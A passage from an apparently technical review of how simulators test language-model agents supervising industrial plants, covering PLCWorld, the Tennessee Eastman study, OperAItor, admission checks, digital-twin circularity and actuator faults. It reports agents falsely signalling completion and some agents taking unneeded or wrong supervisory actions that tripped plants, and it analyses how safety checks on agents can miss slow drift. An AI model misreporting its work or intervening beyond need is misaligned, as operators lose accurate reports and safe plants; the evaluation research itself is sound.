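Four practitioners, each with at least five years' experience in industrial automation, reviewed the task descriptions, and the researchers revised 18 tasks in response. The few mismatches in the comparison described earlier with an independent implementation came from differences in how the two converted times and handled numbers too large for their variables. The other implementation's compiler rejected 979 of the 2,200 programs, so the near-perfect agreement applies to a little over half of them.

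All of these checks could pass even if the plant model is wrong. Suppose the real grippers take up to 0.40 seconds to close, but the developer entered 0.20 by mistake. A reference program that waits for the holding sensor still succeeds. The counterexamples still break the rules they are meant to break, because the researchers designed them for the mistaken model. The two implementations still agree, because both use the same simulated gripper.

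Of these checks, only the practitioners' review draws on outside knowledge of equipment, so a reviewer might notice that 0.20 seconds looks too fast. But the reviewers judged whether each group of tasks was plausible, and asked for minor changes on that point in 8 of 24 assessments. Finding the error reliably would require timing real grippers, and Kim and colleagues state that they have not compared the simulated responses with physical measurements.

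### Faults that do not depend on exact physics

Simulators built on states and rules are most useful for finding faults that don't depend on timing. For example, a program that won't make a delivery until the receiver confirms it will wait forever, however fast the gripper moves. To reveal this kind of fault, the plant model has to get the order of events right, but its timings can be quite wrong without changing the result.

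These simulators can test whether a program follows a safe order of operations, provided the evaluator's rules allow every safe order. One reviewer noticed that a PLCWorld task seemed to require the machine's axes to return in a fixed sequence, although other sequences were safe. The researchers rewrote the task to allow any return movement that kept the protected space clear. Without that change, a reader could have mistaken a sensible program for an unsafe one.

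Preconditions and interlocks suit this kind of simulator for the same reason. Checking a rule such as "do not enable the motor before the request arrives" requires only the command, the request and the time of each. These rules also need careful wording. The original text of one task left unclear whether a program could enable the motor early with its target set to its current position, so that nothing would move. After a reviewer pointed this out, the researchers specified that enabling the motor early was a violation in itself. The evaluator recorded conflicting commands or prohibited operations in 29.6% of GPT-5.5's 520 unsuccessful or unsafe cases.

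False claims of completion are also easy to catch. When a PLCWorld program sets its "finished" signal, the evaluator checks the plant one scan later and keeps monitoring it until the test ends. It recorded premature claims in 2.7% of unsuccessful or unsafe cases for GPT-5.5 and 21.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. The true shares may be higher, because some cases have no record of which rule failed. The same method would catch an agent that reports a valve as closed when it has only sent the command, as long as the simulator can represent a valve that stays open after receiving the command.

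Timing is harder to test with rules alone. A model told that the gripper needs at most 0.20 seconds can write a program that waits 0.25 seconds and then lifts without checking the grip. That program passes at every permitted gripper speed, and so does one that waits for the holding sensor. Testing with a gripper that takes 0.30 seconds would distinguish the two, but the task doesn't allow a gripper that slow.

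## Simulators that compute a continuous process

To follow a slow drift in the tank's level, a simulator has to calculate how the level changes over time. Engineers do this with differential equations, which give how fast each quantity is changing at a given moment. Chemical engineers have modelled whole plants this way for decades, and researchers have begun to let language models supervise the simulated plants.

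### The tank as an equation

Most of these models have the same general form:

dx/dt = f(x, u, d)

y = h(x) + v

The functions f and h correspond to F and H in PLCWorld's equations, except that f gives the state's rate of change instead of the next state. The plant's state is x, u is the inputs that controllers can change, d is the disturbances (such as a change in the raw material), and v is the sensor noise in the measurements y.

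The tank has a single state, its level L. If the tank has floor area A, the volume of water changes by whatever flows in minus whatever flows out:

A · dL/dt = q_in − q_out

The valve opening determines q_in, and the rest of the plant determines q_out. Suppose the floor area is 2 m², the open valve lets in 10 litres per second, and the plant draws 6. The extra 4 litres per second raise the level by 2 mm per second, so the level takes 150 seconds to rise from 1.20 m to 1.50 m. A simulator reaches the same answer in small steps. It multiplies the level's current rate of change by a short time interval, adds the result to the level, and then recalculates the flows.

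An equation like this can show harm that appears long after the action that caused it. Suppose an agent switches the level loop to manual at 1.50 m and leaves the valve open slightly too far, so that inflow exceeds outflow by 0.1 litres per second. Ten minutes later the level has risen 3 cm, and a test that stopped there would record a success. With the interlock off, the tank overflows 10,000 seconds (almost three hours) after the agent's action.

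Chemical plants are harder to supervise than the tank. One vessel's outflow is often the next vessel's inflow, so correcting one can cause a shortage in another. Some processes are also unstable, so a small deviation grows on its own. In a reactor that gives off heat, a rise in temperature speeds up the reaction, which then gives off more heat. If the deviation grows in proportion to its size, it follows δ(t) = δ₀eᵃᵗ. With a growth rate a of 0.5 per hour, an initial deviation δ₀ of 1 degree becomes 2.7 degrees after two hours and 20 degrees after six. Regulatory controllers continuously counteract this growth, and a supervising agent depends on them.

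### Reasoning models on the Tennessee Eastman process

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant, based on a real industrial process, that control engineers have used as a benchmark since 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which purifies the product. The plant is unstable without control. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses it to test whether language models can do a human operator's job when a disturbance exceeds what the ordinary controllers can handle.

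The model has 50 state variables, 12 inputs and 41 measurements. The simulator advances the equations every 1.8 seconds, and the controllers run every 36 seconds. An episode lasts 48 simulated hours unless the plant trips first. The plant trips if the reactor gets too hot, its pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals, or the contents of any of three vessels go out of range.

The language models could change nine setpoints within fixed limits, switch on additional control functions, start one of four prepared procedures such as a staged production cut, shut the plant down, or do nothing. They could not move valves directly. The software called the model when a new alarm sounded and every two hours, up to 12 times per episode. It applied each accepted action after a simulated delay of three minutes.

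Alhazmi used two comparison controllers from a published control strategy for this plant. The "reference" controller includes the strategy's functions for correcting the mix of reactants and for cutting production as the plant nears a limit. The weaker "baseline" controller lacks both. Alhazmi ran each configuration through 13 scenarios with three noise seeds each, making 39 episodes. Five scenarios need no intervention, five trip the plant under the baseline controller, and three change the required product grade by more than the baseline controller can follow.

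| Configuration | Episodes within all limits (of 39) | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline controller | 24 | none |
| Reference controller | 39 | none |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |

The gap between the models and the baseline is less impressive than it looks, because Alhazmi set the severity of the disturbances so that the baseline would trip in all 15 episodes of the second group and the reference in none. The models could also switch on both of the functions that the baseline lacked. A simple table of rules with the same information and permissions kept the plant within its limits as well as the models did. The results therefore show that the models could choose among prepared remedies, but these scenarios did not require a language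 model.

Alhazmi acknowledges this and bases the case for reasoning on diagnosis. Sonnet-5 at high effort named the right cause in all 15 of those episodes, and the rule table named it in two. This comparison favours the language model, because the rule table only reacts to alarms. An episode also counted as correct if any of the model's diagnoses was right, and the model's final diagnosis was right less often.

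Only three of the 156 episodes with a language model ended in a trip, but they show why long episodes matter. In one of them, GLM-5.2 faced a disturbance that the ordinary controllers could have handled alone. Reactor pressure was normal and no variable was approaching a limit, but the model diagnosed several simultaneous faults and began changing settings. The stripper slowly drained, and the plant tripped 16.5 hours into the episode. Every change had passed the software's checks. A test that ended after an eight-hour shift would have missed the failure. The four model configurations intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action, and this was the only one of those 42 that ended in a trip.

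The results also depended on how the software presented the plant. At first its summary listed the target and actual product grade without calculating the difference. In one scenario Sonnet-5 left the grade 13.6 mole per cent off target in all three runs. After Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the model corrected the grade in all nine grade-change episodes. These episodes used the same scenarios that had exposed the problem, so they can't show how many similar omissions remain.

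### Disturbances without broken equipment

Alhazmi disturbed the process only through channels built into the public simulator and added no artificial sensor or actuator faults. Of the five scenarios that trip the baseline, four start with the wrong mix of reactants in the feed and the fifth starts with the loss of a feed.

This choice makes the test easier to repeat and trust. Other researchers can recreate the disturbances without modifying the simulator, and Alhazmi could not invent faults that suited the agent. The reference controller also shows that a successful response exists in every case.

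The drawback is that the study provides little evidence about broken equipment. The models chose their diagnoses from a list of twelve, which included a stuck valve and a faulty sensor. In the one episode that Sonnet-5 lost at low effort, it blamed a sticking valve when the real cause was the mix of reactants. It switched on the function that cuts production instead of the one that corrects the mix, and the plant tripped after 11.6 hours. At high effort the same model found the right cause and kept the plant running for 48 hours. Wrongly diagnosing a valve fault can therefore be enough to trip the plant. But the scenarios that trip the baseline cannot show whether a model would recognize a valve that had actually stuck, or a pressure sensor that read too low.

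### Broken pumps and valves in OperAItor

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) presents a benchmark centred on equipment faults. Its invented plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and separates the two in a distillation column. Vapour rich in acetone rises through the column, condenses at the top and collects in a vessel called the reflux drum. One pump returns part of this liquid to the column as reflux, and another withdraws the rest as product. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pump trains, each with a running pump and a standby. Eleven safety functions can override commands, and six of them stop the plant.

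The balance for the liquid in the reactor is the tank equation with a leak added:

dM/dt = F − (F_out + F_leak)

The full model has 113 variables. Differential equations govern 41 of them, and algebraic equations determine the other 72 at each moment. The simulator normally advances in six-second steps, and the controllers act once a minute.

OperAItor tracks a command through four stages: the controller's request, the agent's change to it, any override by the safety functions, and what the equipment delivers. Actuator and equipment faults enter at the last stage. For example, a safety function may order the hydrogen vent fully open when the damaged valve can open only to 20%. The safety logic has then worked correctly, but the pressure may keep rising. CritBench's simulated circuit breaker doesn't have this last stage.

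The benchmark uses ten faults:

| Equipment | What the simulator changes |
|---|---|
| Feed, reflux, distillate and bottoms pumps (four faults) | The running pump stops, and flow returns only when the standby starts |
| Reactor outlet valve | Maximum flow falls to 20% of the design value |
| Hydrogen vent valve | Maximum opening falls to 20% over ten minutes |
| Reactor heater | Output sticks at its highest setting |
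| Reactor pressure sensor | The reading is 1.2 bar too low |
| Condenser | Cooling effectiveness falls to 20% |
| Reflux drum | Liquid leaks out at 100 kmol per hour |

These faults are simplified versions of real ones, each with a fixed starting time and size. The safety functions read the plant's true state, so a biased sensor can give false readings to the controllers and the agent but not to the safety functions.

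The leaking drum shows what the equations add to a test. The amount of liquid in the drum changes according to

dM_d/dt = F_cond − (R + D + F_leak),

where F_cond is the liquid arriving from the condenser, R is the reflux and D is the product withdrawn. The level controller works by changing D. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint while the drum was leaking. The controller withdrew more product to reach the new target, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened. The setpoint was valid, and the controller followed it correctly.

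Vyas and Mercangöz combined the faults into 20 scenarios, 18 of which ended in a plant stop when there was no agent. They then tested four small language models with five ways of checking a proposed action. The simplest check tested only whether the command was valid. The others were a second call to the same language model, a simulation on a digital twin, a set of fixed rules called ADMIT, and those rules followed by a simulation. The rules covered matters such as evidence, authority and operating procedure. The table gives the number of plant stops in the 20 scenarios.

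| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second model call | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Each combination ran once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed a large difference, and the fixed rules helped it most. Vyas and Mercangöz caution that the rules may not account for all of the improvement, because the model also had to fill in a structured record for each action to satisfy them, and this may have steered it toward starting the standby pump. In an earlier version of the test, GPT-5 nano could decide again every five minutes while a fault lasted. The twin and the fixed rules each reduced its stops from nine to five, while the second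 model call raised them to eleven.

In all these runs, the process clock stopped during each decision, so the agent had as much time as it needed. With the digital twin, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds per decision. If the reflux pump fails and nobody acts, the plant trips about 414 seconds later. On a running plant, a decision of average length would end about nine seconds before the trip, even if it began the moment the pump failed.

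### An admission check on a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) studies one distillation column in more detail. Column A, a standard research model, has 40 stages and 82 state variables. Every five minutes, an agent proposes target purities for the top and bottom products, and ordinary controllers adjust the flows to reach those targets.

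The two purities affect each other strongly. Engineers measure this with the relative gain, which is an input's effect on its own output with the other loop switched off, divided by its effect when the other loop holds the other output steady. A value of 1 means the other loop makes no difference. In Column A the value is about 36, so an adjustment that works well with one loop running has about 1/36 of the effect when both are running.

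Before an agent's new target takes effect, an admission check copies the current state of the plant and simulates the next 30 minutes. It tests the result against nine constraints, which cover purity, liquid levels, physically possible flows and actuator limits. If the simulation breaks a constraint, the software blocks the new target and keeps the last accepted one. If the agent's first target fails, the run ends because there is no accepted target to keep.

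Rosenthal compared the agent, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a model predictive controller, which plans its moves with a simplified model of the plant. Error was the distance from the required purity, added up over time. When the column started away from its targets, the agent's 95th-percentile error was about 36% of the controller's. However, roughly 416 of the agent's 800 runs on this task broke down, and if the comparison excludes them, it overstates the agent's performance. When the column started on target and the feed then changed, the agent's error was about ten times the controller's. A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, had about 1.7 times the controller's error on feed changes.

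Part of the agent's trouble came from an ambiguous prompt. At one operating point, after an increase in feed, the agent treated the drifting purity as its new target in six of ten runs and followed it further from the specification. The admission check reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.46 to 0.77, but it could not stop the drift from starting, because each small change looked safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time the check blocked a proposal, the last accepted target was already wrong. One clarifying instruction in the prompt, with no admission check, prevented the behaviour in all ten runs.

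The number of blocked proposals is a poor measure of how many were dangerous. The check blocked 590 proposals, 534 of them because of a single purity limit. The specification called for 99% purity at the top of the column, and the check's upper limit was also 99%. The controllers tended to settle less than 0.07 percentage points above the target, which the check counted as a violation. An excess that small normally adds cost, not danger. At one operating point, the check rejected the specification itself in all 50 runs, and the runs ended before any disturbance began.

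Rosenthal also sorted the blocks by their effect. In 318 cases, the software corrected an off-specification proposal by replacing it with the specification. In 221, the proposal already matched the specification, so the replacement changed nothing. The remaining 51 blocks ended the run.

The study includes no equipment faults. The disturbances were changes of 20% in feed flow and 10% in feed composition, and one of the five test conditions had no disturbance. The actuator limits therefore concern how far the controllers may push working equipment.

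### When one model both approves and scores

In all three studies, software can simulate a proposed action before the plant receives it. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with a digital twin. One agent plans a recovery, and another turns the plan into commands. The twin simulates the commands starting from the faulty state, and fixed rules determine whether they are approved or sent back for revision. If the agents find no acceptable plan in time, a safety system takes over.

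The test used a simulated mixing unit with clogged lines, leaks, weak or failed pumps, and sensor faults. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with a fault, and GPT-4o-mini in 41. The monitoring software showed the agents which fault had occurred, and the twin used the same information. A twin on a working plant would have to rely on a diagnosis that might be wrong.

On a real plant, an imperfect twin can still catch many bad commands. In a simulated evaluation, however, the twin and the plant may be the same program, which makes the test circular. Let M be the model that checks an action a, and P the plant model that determines the score. The check uses an estimated state x̂, while the plant has the true state x:

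approve a if M(x̂, a) stays within the limits

score a as safe if P(x, a) stays within the limits

If M and P are identical and x̂ equals x, the two tests must agree throughout the forecast unless something new happens. A perfect record of safe approvals would then be no evidence that either model is accurate.

Suppose an agent is about to fill the tank to 1.98 m with the interlock off, and both the twin and the simulated plant assume that the valve closes instantly. The twin predicts a peak of 1.98 m and approves the action. The simulated plant then reaches the same peak and records a safe result. If the real valve stays open for 15 seconds after the command to close, the level rises another 3 cm and the real tank overflows.

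Rosenthal's check is circular in this way because it runs on an exact copy of the plant and its state. The reported detection rate was 100% over 1,839 proposals, which the paper describes as true "by construction". The purity errors are more informative because they come from the whole run and can reveal a slow drift that every 30-minute check missed. However, they still reflect a check that has the plant's exact current state and equations.

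The digital twin in OperAItor has the same advantage. Vyas and Mercangöz call it an "oracle matched-model clone", meaning that it starts from the true state and includes every active fault. The check that combines fixed rules with simulation uses the same clone. The other three checks run no forecast, so comparing them with each other avoids this problem. The fixed rules are still not fully independent of the test, because their supporting material comes from the simulator's own plant definitions and includes the 20 benchmark cases.

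Even a perfect twin did not reduce the number of stops for the three larger models in the table. One reason may be that some scenarios had no good answer. In the four with a loss of condenser cooling, a separate search found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits, though a combination might have worked.

Alhazmi comes closest to avoiding the circularity. The forecast uses the plant's normal equations, but it starts from a state estimated from measurements and is not given the true disturbance. It can therefore be wrong, and it did approve actions that later contributed to trips. Alhazmi also repeated the high-effort Sonnet-5 runs without the forecast check, and then without any checks, and the plant stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes both times. The forecast cannot account for the good score in the original runs because it never rejected a proposal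 in them.

However, Sonnet-5 could still use the shared simulator in the reruns to try out an action before proposing it, and its instructions included a table of the plant's responses calculated from the same equations. The reruns show that the model did not need a check on its final decision, but they do not show how well it would do if the plant behaved differently from the simulator.

An evaluator can test this by making the two models different. In the tank example, the checking model could keep its instant valve while the simulated plant gets a valve with a 15-second delay. The tank would then overflow even though the check had approved the action. The evaluator could try several delays to find how much error the check tolerates, but only measurements at a particular site can show how much error to expect there.

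### From a published model to a particular plant

These simulators are good at exposing supervisory decisions that would be wrong in almost any plant. For example, lowering the level setpoint of a leaking drum is a mistake regardless of the drum's exact size, because of the mass balance and the way the level loop works. GPT-5 nano made this mistake even with the clock stopped and reliable information about the drum's level, and it would have less help in a real control room. Successes carry over to real plants less easily, since they may depend on a delay, a safety margin or a fault that is modeled incorrectly.

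The simulators can also show where a conventional controller does better than an agent. Rosenthal's results give a good reason to leave routine control of Column A to the conventional controller, but they don't establish that the agent would be ten times worse on another column.

None of the three main plant models is a validated model of a particular site. The Tennessee Eastman process has industrial origins, but other plants have different vessels, valves and controller settings. OperAItor's reactor has no obvious real counterpart. Industrial plants normally run its reaction in a gas at much higher temperatures, while the simulator runs it in a liquid at about 63 °C. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 178 automated tests and found that cutting the time step to a quarter of its length changed temperatures by about 0.001 degrees. They state that such tests support the model's numerical consistency, not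 its fidelity to an industrial plant. Rosenthal describes the Python version of Column A as "validated" against published reference trajectories. This is good evidence that the code reproduces the standard model, but it does not test the model against a working column.

To use a published model at a particular site, engineers would need to fit it to measurements from that site and test its predictions on data they had not used for the fitting. They would have to repeat this as the equipment aged. Suppose scale builds up in the tank's inlet pipe and reduces the maximum inflow from 10 litres per second to 8. The mass balance is still correct, but filling the tank from 1.20 m to 1.50 m now takes 300 seconds instead of 150. An agent that relied on the 150-second figure might decide after 240 seconds that the valve had stuck.

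## What real actuators do that simulated ones usually do not

Real valves can stick, respond late, move slowly, wear out and stop short of the commanded position, although an agent can also mistake a slow fill for a fault in a healthy valve. Many simulators leave out these valve behaviors and set the valve's position equal to the command.

Feng and colleagues list the assumptions that simulators of physical AI systems commonly share: calibrated sensors, noise within known bounds, a fixed delay, actuators that respond the same way every time, simplified contact between objects, and episodes that a researcher can fully reset. Real delays make a system slower to notice a hazard and react. Wear, loose joints and heat make movements less accurate and impacts harder. Resetting an episode repairs the plant without any action by the agent, so an evaluator who counts the reset as recovery overstates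 how well the agent coped. The survey does not quantify these effects, although their size can determine whether a tank overflows.

### Delay, speed and limits

Take a tank with a floor area A of 1 m². Its inlet valve lets in q = 0.02 m³/s when fully open, and proportionally less when partly closed. Nothing flows out, so the level rises 2 cm per second with the valve fully open. The agent orders the valve shut when the level reaches 1.80 m.

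Let u be the valve's commanded opening and x its actual opening, both from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). With an ideal valve, x = u and the level stops at 1.80 m.

A real valve first has a dead time, t_d, in which nothing moves. The command has to cross the network and wait for the next scan, and then air pressure or motor torque has to build up:

x(t) = u(t − t_d)

The valve also has a limited speed. If a full stroke takes T seconds, then

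|dx/dt| ≤ 1/T

During a steady closing stroke the valve is half open on average, so the stroke admits as much water as a fully open valve would in T/2 seconds. The level therefore rises after the order by

Δh = (q/A)(t_d + T/2)

With a dead time of 3 seconds and a stroke of 20 seconds, the level would rise another 0.02 × (3 + 10) = 0.26 m after the order to close the valve. That would take it to 2.06 m, but the tank overflows at 2.00 m. About 60 litres would spill, starting about 12 seconds after the order. The interlock at 1.90 m would not help, because the level passes that mark about 5 seconds after the order, when the valve is already closing as fast as it can. An agent that acts once every 36 seconds would miss the whole event.

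The formula also shows how accurate a simulator has to be for this one question. Ordering the valve shut at 1.80 m is safe only if t_d + T/2 is at most 10 seconds. For a simulated valve with a dead time of 2 seconds and a stroke of 12 seconds, the sum is 8 seconds, so the order wrongly appears safe even though the developer included both effects. With a dead time of 5 seconds and a stroke of 16 seconds, both values are wrong, but their sum is 13 seconds, the same as for the real valve, so the simulated level is exactly right.

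Saturation is the limit on how far the valve can move:

x = min(1, max(0, u))

If the plant began to draw 25 litres per second from this tank, the level would fall even with the valve fully open, and no command could stop it. Many controllers add up the gap between the target level and the measured level over time. A controller without protection against this buildup keeps adding during such a shortage, and may then hold the valve open long after the level has recovered.

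### Lost motion and sticking

An actuator moves a valve through mechanical linkages, and *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) attributes many valve problems to loose or worn linkages. When the actuator reverses, it has to take up the slack before the valve moves. Engineers use "backlash" for this slack and "deadband" for the range of commands that has no effect.

*Hydraulic Parameter Estimation for District Heating Based on Laboratory Experiments* (2024) estimates a valve's true position from its commands with a simple rule:

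xₖ = xₖ₋₁ if |uₖ − xₖ₋₁| ≤ δ

xₖ = uₖ − δ if the command is further above the old position than δ

xₖ = uₖ + δ if it is further below

The valve doesn't move for small changes in the command, and for larger ones it stops short of the commanded position by δ. The paper sets δ by hand at 0.015 but lists tested values from 0.05 to 0.20, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. If 0.015 is a fraction of full travel, a tank valve closing from fully open would stop 1.5% open. The tank would then overflow after about 11 minutes, unless the actuator presses the valve past the zero mark onto its seat, as many do.

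Friction adds a jump. The packing that seals the valve stem can grip it until the actuator pushes hard enough, and the stem then breaks free and moves suddenly. Engineers call this stiction. Damarla (2026), in *Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment (CORAL)*, simulates it with a model that Choudhury and colleagues published in 2005 and that needs only two parameters. S is how far the controller's signal must move after a reversal before the valve responds, and J is the size of the jump when it does. If u_r is the signal at the last reversal, a simplified form of the model is

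xₖ = xₖ₋₁ while |uₖ − u_r| ≤ S

xₖ = uₖ − d(S − J)/2 once the signal has moved further than S

where d is +1 for a rising signal and −1 for a falling one. The full model also covers a valve that stops and then continues in the same direction.

Suppose S is 5% of the range and J is 2%. The signal has risen to 50%, so the valve is at 48.5%. The controller now lowers its signal, but the valve stays at 48.5% until the signal falls below 45%. The valve then jumps to 46.5% and follows 1.5 points above the signal. If J is zero, the jump disappears, leaving only backlash with δ = S/2. Damarla's simulations use values of S from 0.5 to 10 and of J from 0.1 to 5.

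The jump can make a control loop oscillate. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) explains that while the valve sticks, the part of the controller that adds up the error keeps changing the signal to overcome the friction. The valve then moves too far, and the controller has to move it back. According to Damarla, the oscillation can lower product quality, use more energy and wear the valve faster. Poor controller settings or an outside disturbance can also cause oscillation, so an agent that retunes the controller when a level oscillates may be treating the wrong fault. The agent usually can't check the valve directly, because plants rarely measure its actual position.

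Damarla's method detects stiction in valves using only the controller's output and the process measurement. Damarla trained it on 2,721 simulated loops and added 59 real ones because detectors trained only on simulated valves often perform poorly on industrial ones. In a small test on 20 other industrial loops, the method classified 18 correctly. It found all 13 sticking valves but wrongly reported stiction in two of the seven loops that had some other problem.

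Drawing on the experience of their employer, the automation company Honeywell, Desborough and Miller reported in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* that many installed industrial controllers operate very poorly. A faulty valve can spoil a loop's performance even if the controller is good, according to *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice*, and one engineer in a refinery or chemical plant looks after 400 to 500 loops.

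### Ten valves of the same type

If all valves of one type stuck in the same way, a developer could measure one and use its parameters for the rest. Martínez-Jiménez, Miller-Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Tune with Biased Gradients*, give good evidence against this. They worked with electronic throttle valves, which regulate the air supply of a car engine. A spring opens each valve and an electric motor closes it. The researchers fitted a digital twin to the recorded movements of each of ten valves with the same part number. The twins use the equation

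dω/dt = −a₁(θ − θₛ) − a₂ω − a₃ sign(ω) + a₄v

where θ is the valve's angle, ω its speed and v the motor signal. The first term is the spring, which would come to rest at the angle θₛ. The second is friction that grows with speed, the third is friction that only opposes the motion, and the last is the motor. The friction terms have different values for opening and closing. With separate thresholds for breaking free and stops at both ends, each twin has eleven parameters.

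The twins reproduced a rapid test signal with a typical error of 0.9 to 3.5 degrees. On cycles of a slower test that the researchers had kept out of the fitting, the error rose to between 4.9 and 13.9 degrees. Most of this error came from the valves, which stuck in different places from one cycle to the next. One valve's closed position varied between 2 and 30 degrees, and no fixed set of parameters can predict where such a valve will stop next.

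Some friction parameters differed between valves by a factor of more than 100. Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this partly to real differences and partly to the fitting, and their published values suggest that the fitting may account for much of it. Dividing the opening friction a₃ by the motor gain a₄ expresses it in units of the motor signal, which runs from 0 to 255. In these units, it ranges from 0.4 to 42 across the ten valves. But the equation cannot distinguish extra friction in one direction from a shift in the spring's resting angle. Such a shift leaves the sum of the opening and closing friction unchanged, and that sum ranges only from about 28 to 61. The recordings therefore determine the total width of the friction band to within a factor of about two for this type of valve, but provide very little information about the friction in either direction alone.

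The researchers then tried several controllers on two of the real valves and on their twins. The test switched the target between 15 and 65 degrees and measured the typical distance from it. Three of the controllers came from two automatic tuning rules, Gauss–Newton and Adam, which adjust the settings step by step. The results for the second valve were:

| Controller | Error on the real valve | Error on the twin |
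|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton, final settings | 6.71° | 7.27° |
| Adam, best settings on the way | 6.72° | 7.00° |
| Older controller | 7.14° | 6.73° |
| Tuned by hand | 7.25° | 12.57° |
| Adam, final settings | 7.46° | 6.68° |

The first valve's twin ranked its controllers correctly, but anyone who relied on the second valve's twin would have picked the settings that did worst on the real valve. The researchers could not have used the usual check on a model to tell which twin to trust, because the second valve's twin had the smaller error on every set of recorded movements, including the cycles not used for fitting.

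This evidence comes from two valves, and the real controllers differed by less than one degree. Such reversals are less likely in a benchmark that separates agents by large mistakes than in one that ranks them by small differences in how closely they hold a target.

### Wear, lost power and false readings

A worn valve can drift away from the position its command implies. The simplest model adds a slowly growing error:

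x = u + b(t), with b(t) = rt

If a valve's position error grew by 0.1% of full travel per week, after 50 weeks the valve would be 5% open when commanded to close fully. A simulator that starts each episode with a new valve never accumulates that much error.

An otherwise ideal valve that sticks at 5% open still admits 1 litre per second. The water level then rises from 1.80 m at 1 mm per second, and the tank overflows after 200 seconds while the command remains "closed".

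A position sensor would normally reveal this, but the sensor can be wrong too. If it sits on the actuator's side of a worn linkage, it measures where the actuator went, so it can also read "closed" while the valve leaks. A simple model of the reading is

y = x_a + c

where x_a is the actuator's position and c is a calibration error. The only contrary evidence is then the water. An agent that checked the level every 36 seconds would find it 3.6 cm higher each time, and would have five such checks before the overflow. This would be a good test of whether an agent trusts a label over a measurement.

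When the power is cut, some valves stay where they are, and others have a spring that moves them to a fixed position. The throttle valves above spring open. If the tank's inlet valve did the same and lost power with the level at 1.80 m, the tank would overflow within about 10 seconds, whereas a valve that springs shut would stop the flow. A developer needs only one line from the valve's specification to simulate this correctly.

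Alhazmi's Tennessee Eastman study injected no actuator faults, and OperAItor restricted its valves by fixed amounts, so neither tested an agent with a valve that stuck in a different place each time it moved.

### Interlocks that sometimes fail

Simulated interlocks usually work every time, but a real one can fail without anyone noticing because it does nothing visible until it has to act. For instance, a level switch may corrode months before the water reaches it.

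Safety engineers describe this with the average probability of failure on demand, PFDavg. Let λ_DU be the rate of dangerous failures that the system does not detect by itself, and TI the time between full tests. Right after a successful test, the probability that the interlock has failed is close to zero. It then grows roughly in proportion to time and reaches λ_DU × TI just before the next test. The average over the interval is half of that:

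PFDavg ≈ λ_DU × TI / 2

With 2×10⁻⁶ failures per hour and one test a year (8,760 hours), the formula gives about 0.0088, or one failure in roughly 114 demands. It applies to a single interlock with a constant failure rate, and only if each test finds every fault and repairs take little time. The failure rate has to cover the whole chain from the level switch to the valve.

A simulated interlock usually has a PFDavg of zero, meaning it never fails on demand. If an agent lets the level reach the interlock in each of 300 simulated runs, the tank never overflows, and the benchmark may record 300 safe outcomes. If the same demands fell at random times on 300 real tanks with the interlock above, about 2.6 interlocks would be expected to fail. A benchmark that also records how often the agent needed the interlock avoids part of this problem, because readers can then apply a realistic failure probability.

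That calculation works only when demands are rare, because the first overflow would reveal the broken interlock and someone would repair it. For an agent that triggered the interlock once a month, the calculation gives 12 × 0.0088, or about 0.1 overflows a year. That is too high, because the interlock fails this way only 0.0175 times a year on average, and each failure can cause at most one overflow before the repair. A single tank could still overflow up to about once in 57 years from this kind of accident, which cannot happen in the simulation.

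### When a simulation is too harsh

Simulators can also make harm look worse than it would be. A real tank may have an overflow pipe that leads to a drain. If the pipe starts at 1.95 m and can carry 20 litres per second, the level never reaches 2.00 m, even with the inlet fully open. A pressure vessel normally has a relief valve that limits the pressure. A simulator without these parts records a spill or a rupture where the real plant would lose some water or vent some gas.

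Mechanical stops also limit harm. A real valve given a faulty command to open to 130% stops at 100%, but a simulator that multiplies the command by the maximum flow lets in 30% more water than the real valve could. A model can also overstate friction. The second throttle valve's twin predicted that the hand-tuned controller would make the valve swing between 36 and 90 degrees, but the real valve did not.

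Simulated plants often leave out people too. An operator who hears a high-level alarm might close a second valve by hand. Whether this omission matters depends on how fast the accident happens. The valve that sticks at 5% leaves 200 seconds, which may be enough for someone in the control room to respond. With the slow valve, the spill starts 12 seconds after the order, and hardly anyone could help in that time.

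Relief valves, overflow pipes and human operators can fail too. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. If a developer adds an overflow pipe that never fails or an operator who always responds, the simulation will understate the risk instead of overstating it.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. Suppose the real tank has both the slow valve and the overflow pipe, so it does not spill. A simulator with an ideal valve and no pipe correctly predicts no spill. If its developer adds the slow valve but not the pipe, the simulator is more realistic but wrongly predicts a spill. A more detailed actuator model therefore may not make a safety score more accurate unless the developer models the things that limit the damage with equal care.

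### A simulator with motors and friction

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) describes the most detailed recent attempt to simulate actuators, a simulator with seven factory tasks for a wheeled humanoid robot with 75 joints. The paper compares its simulated actuators with those in three other robot benchmarks, LIBERO, RoboCasa365 and ManiSkill3. In all three, a joint produces the force that the controller requests, up to a limit, and the motor has no internal state such as a temperature.

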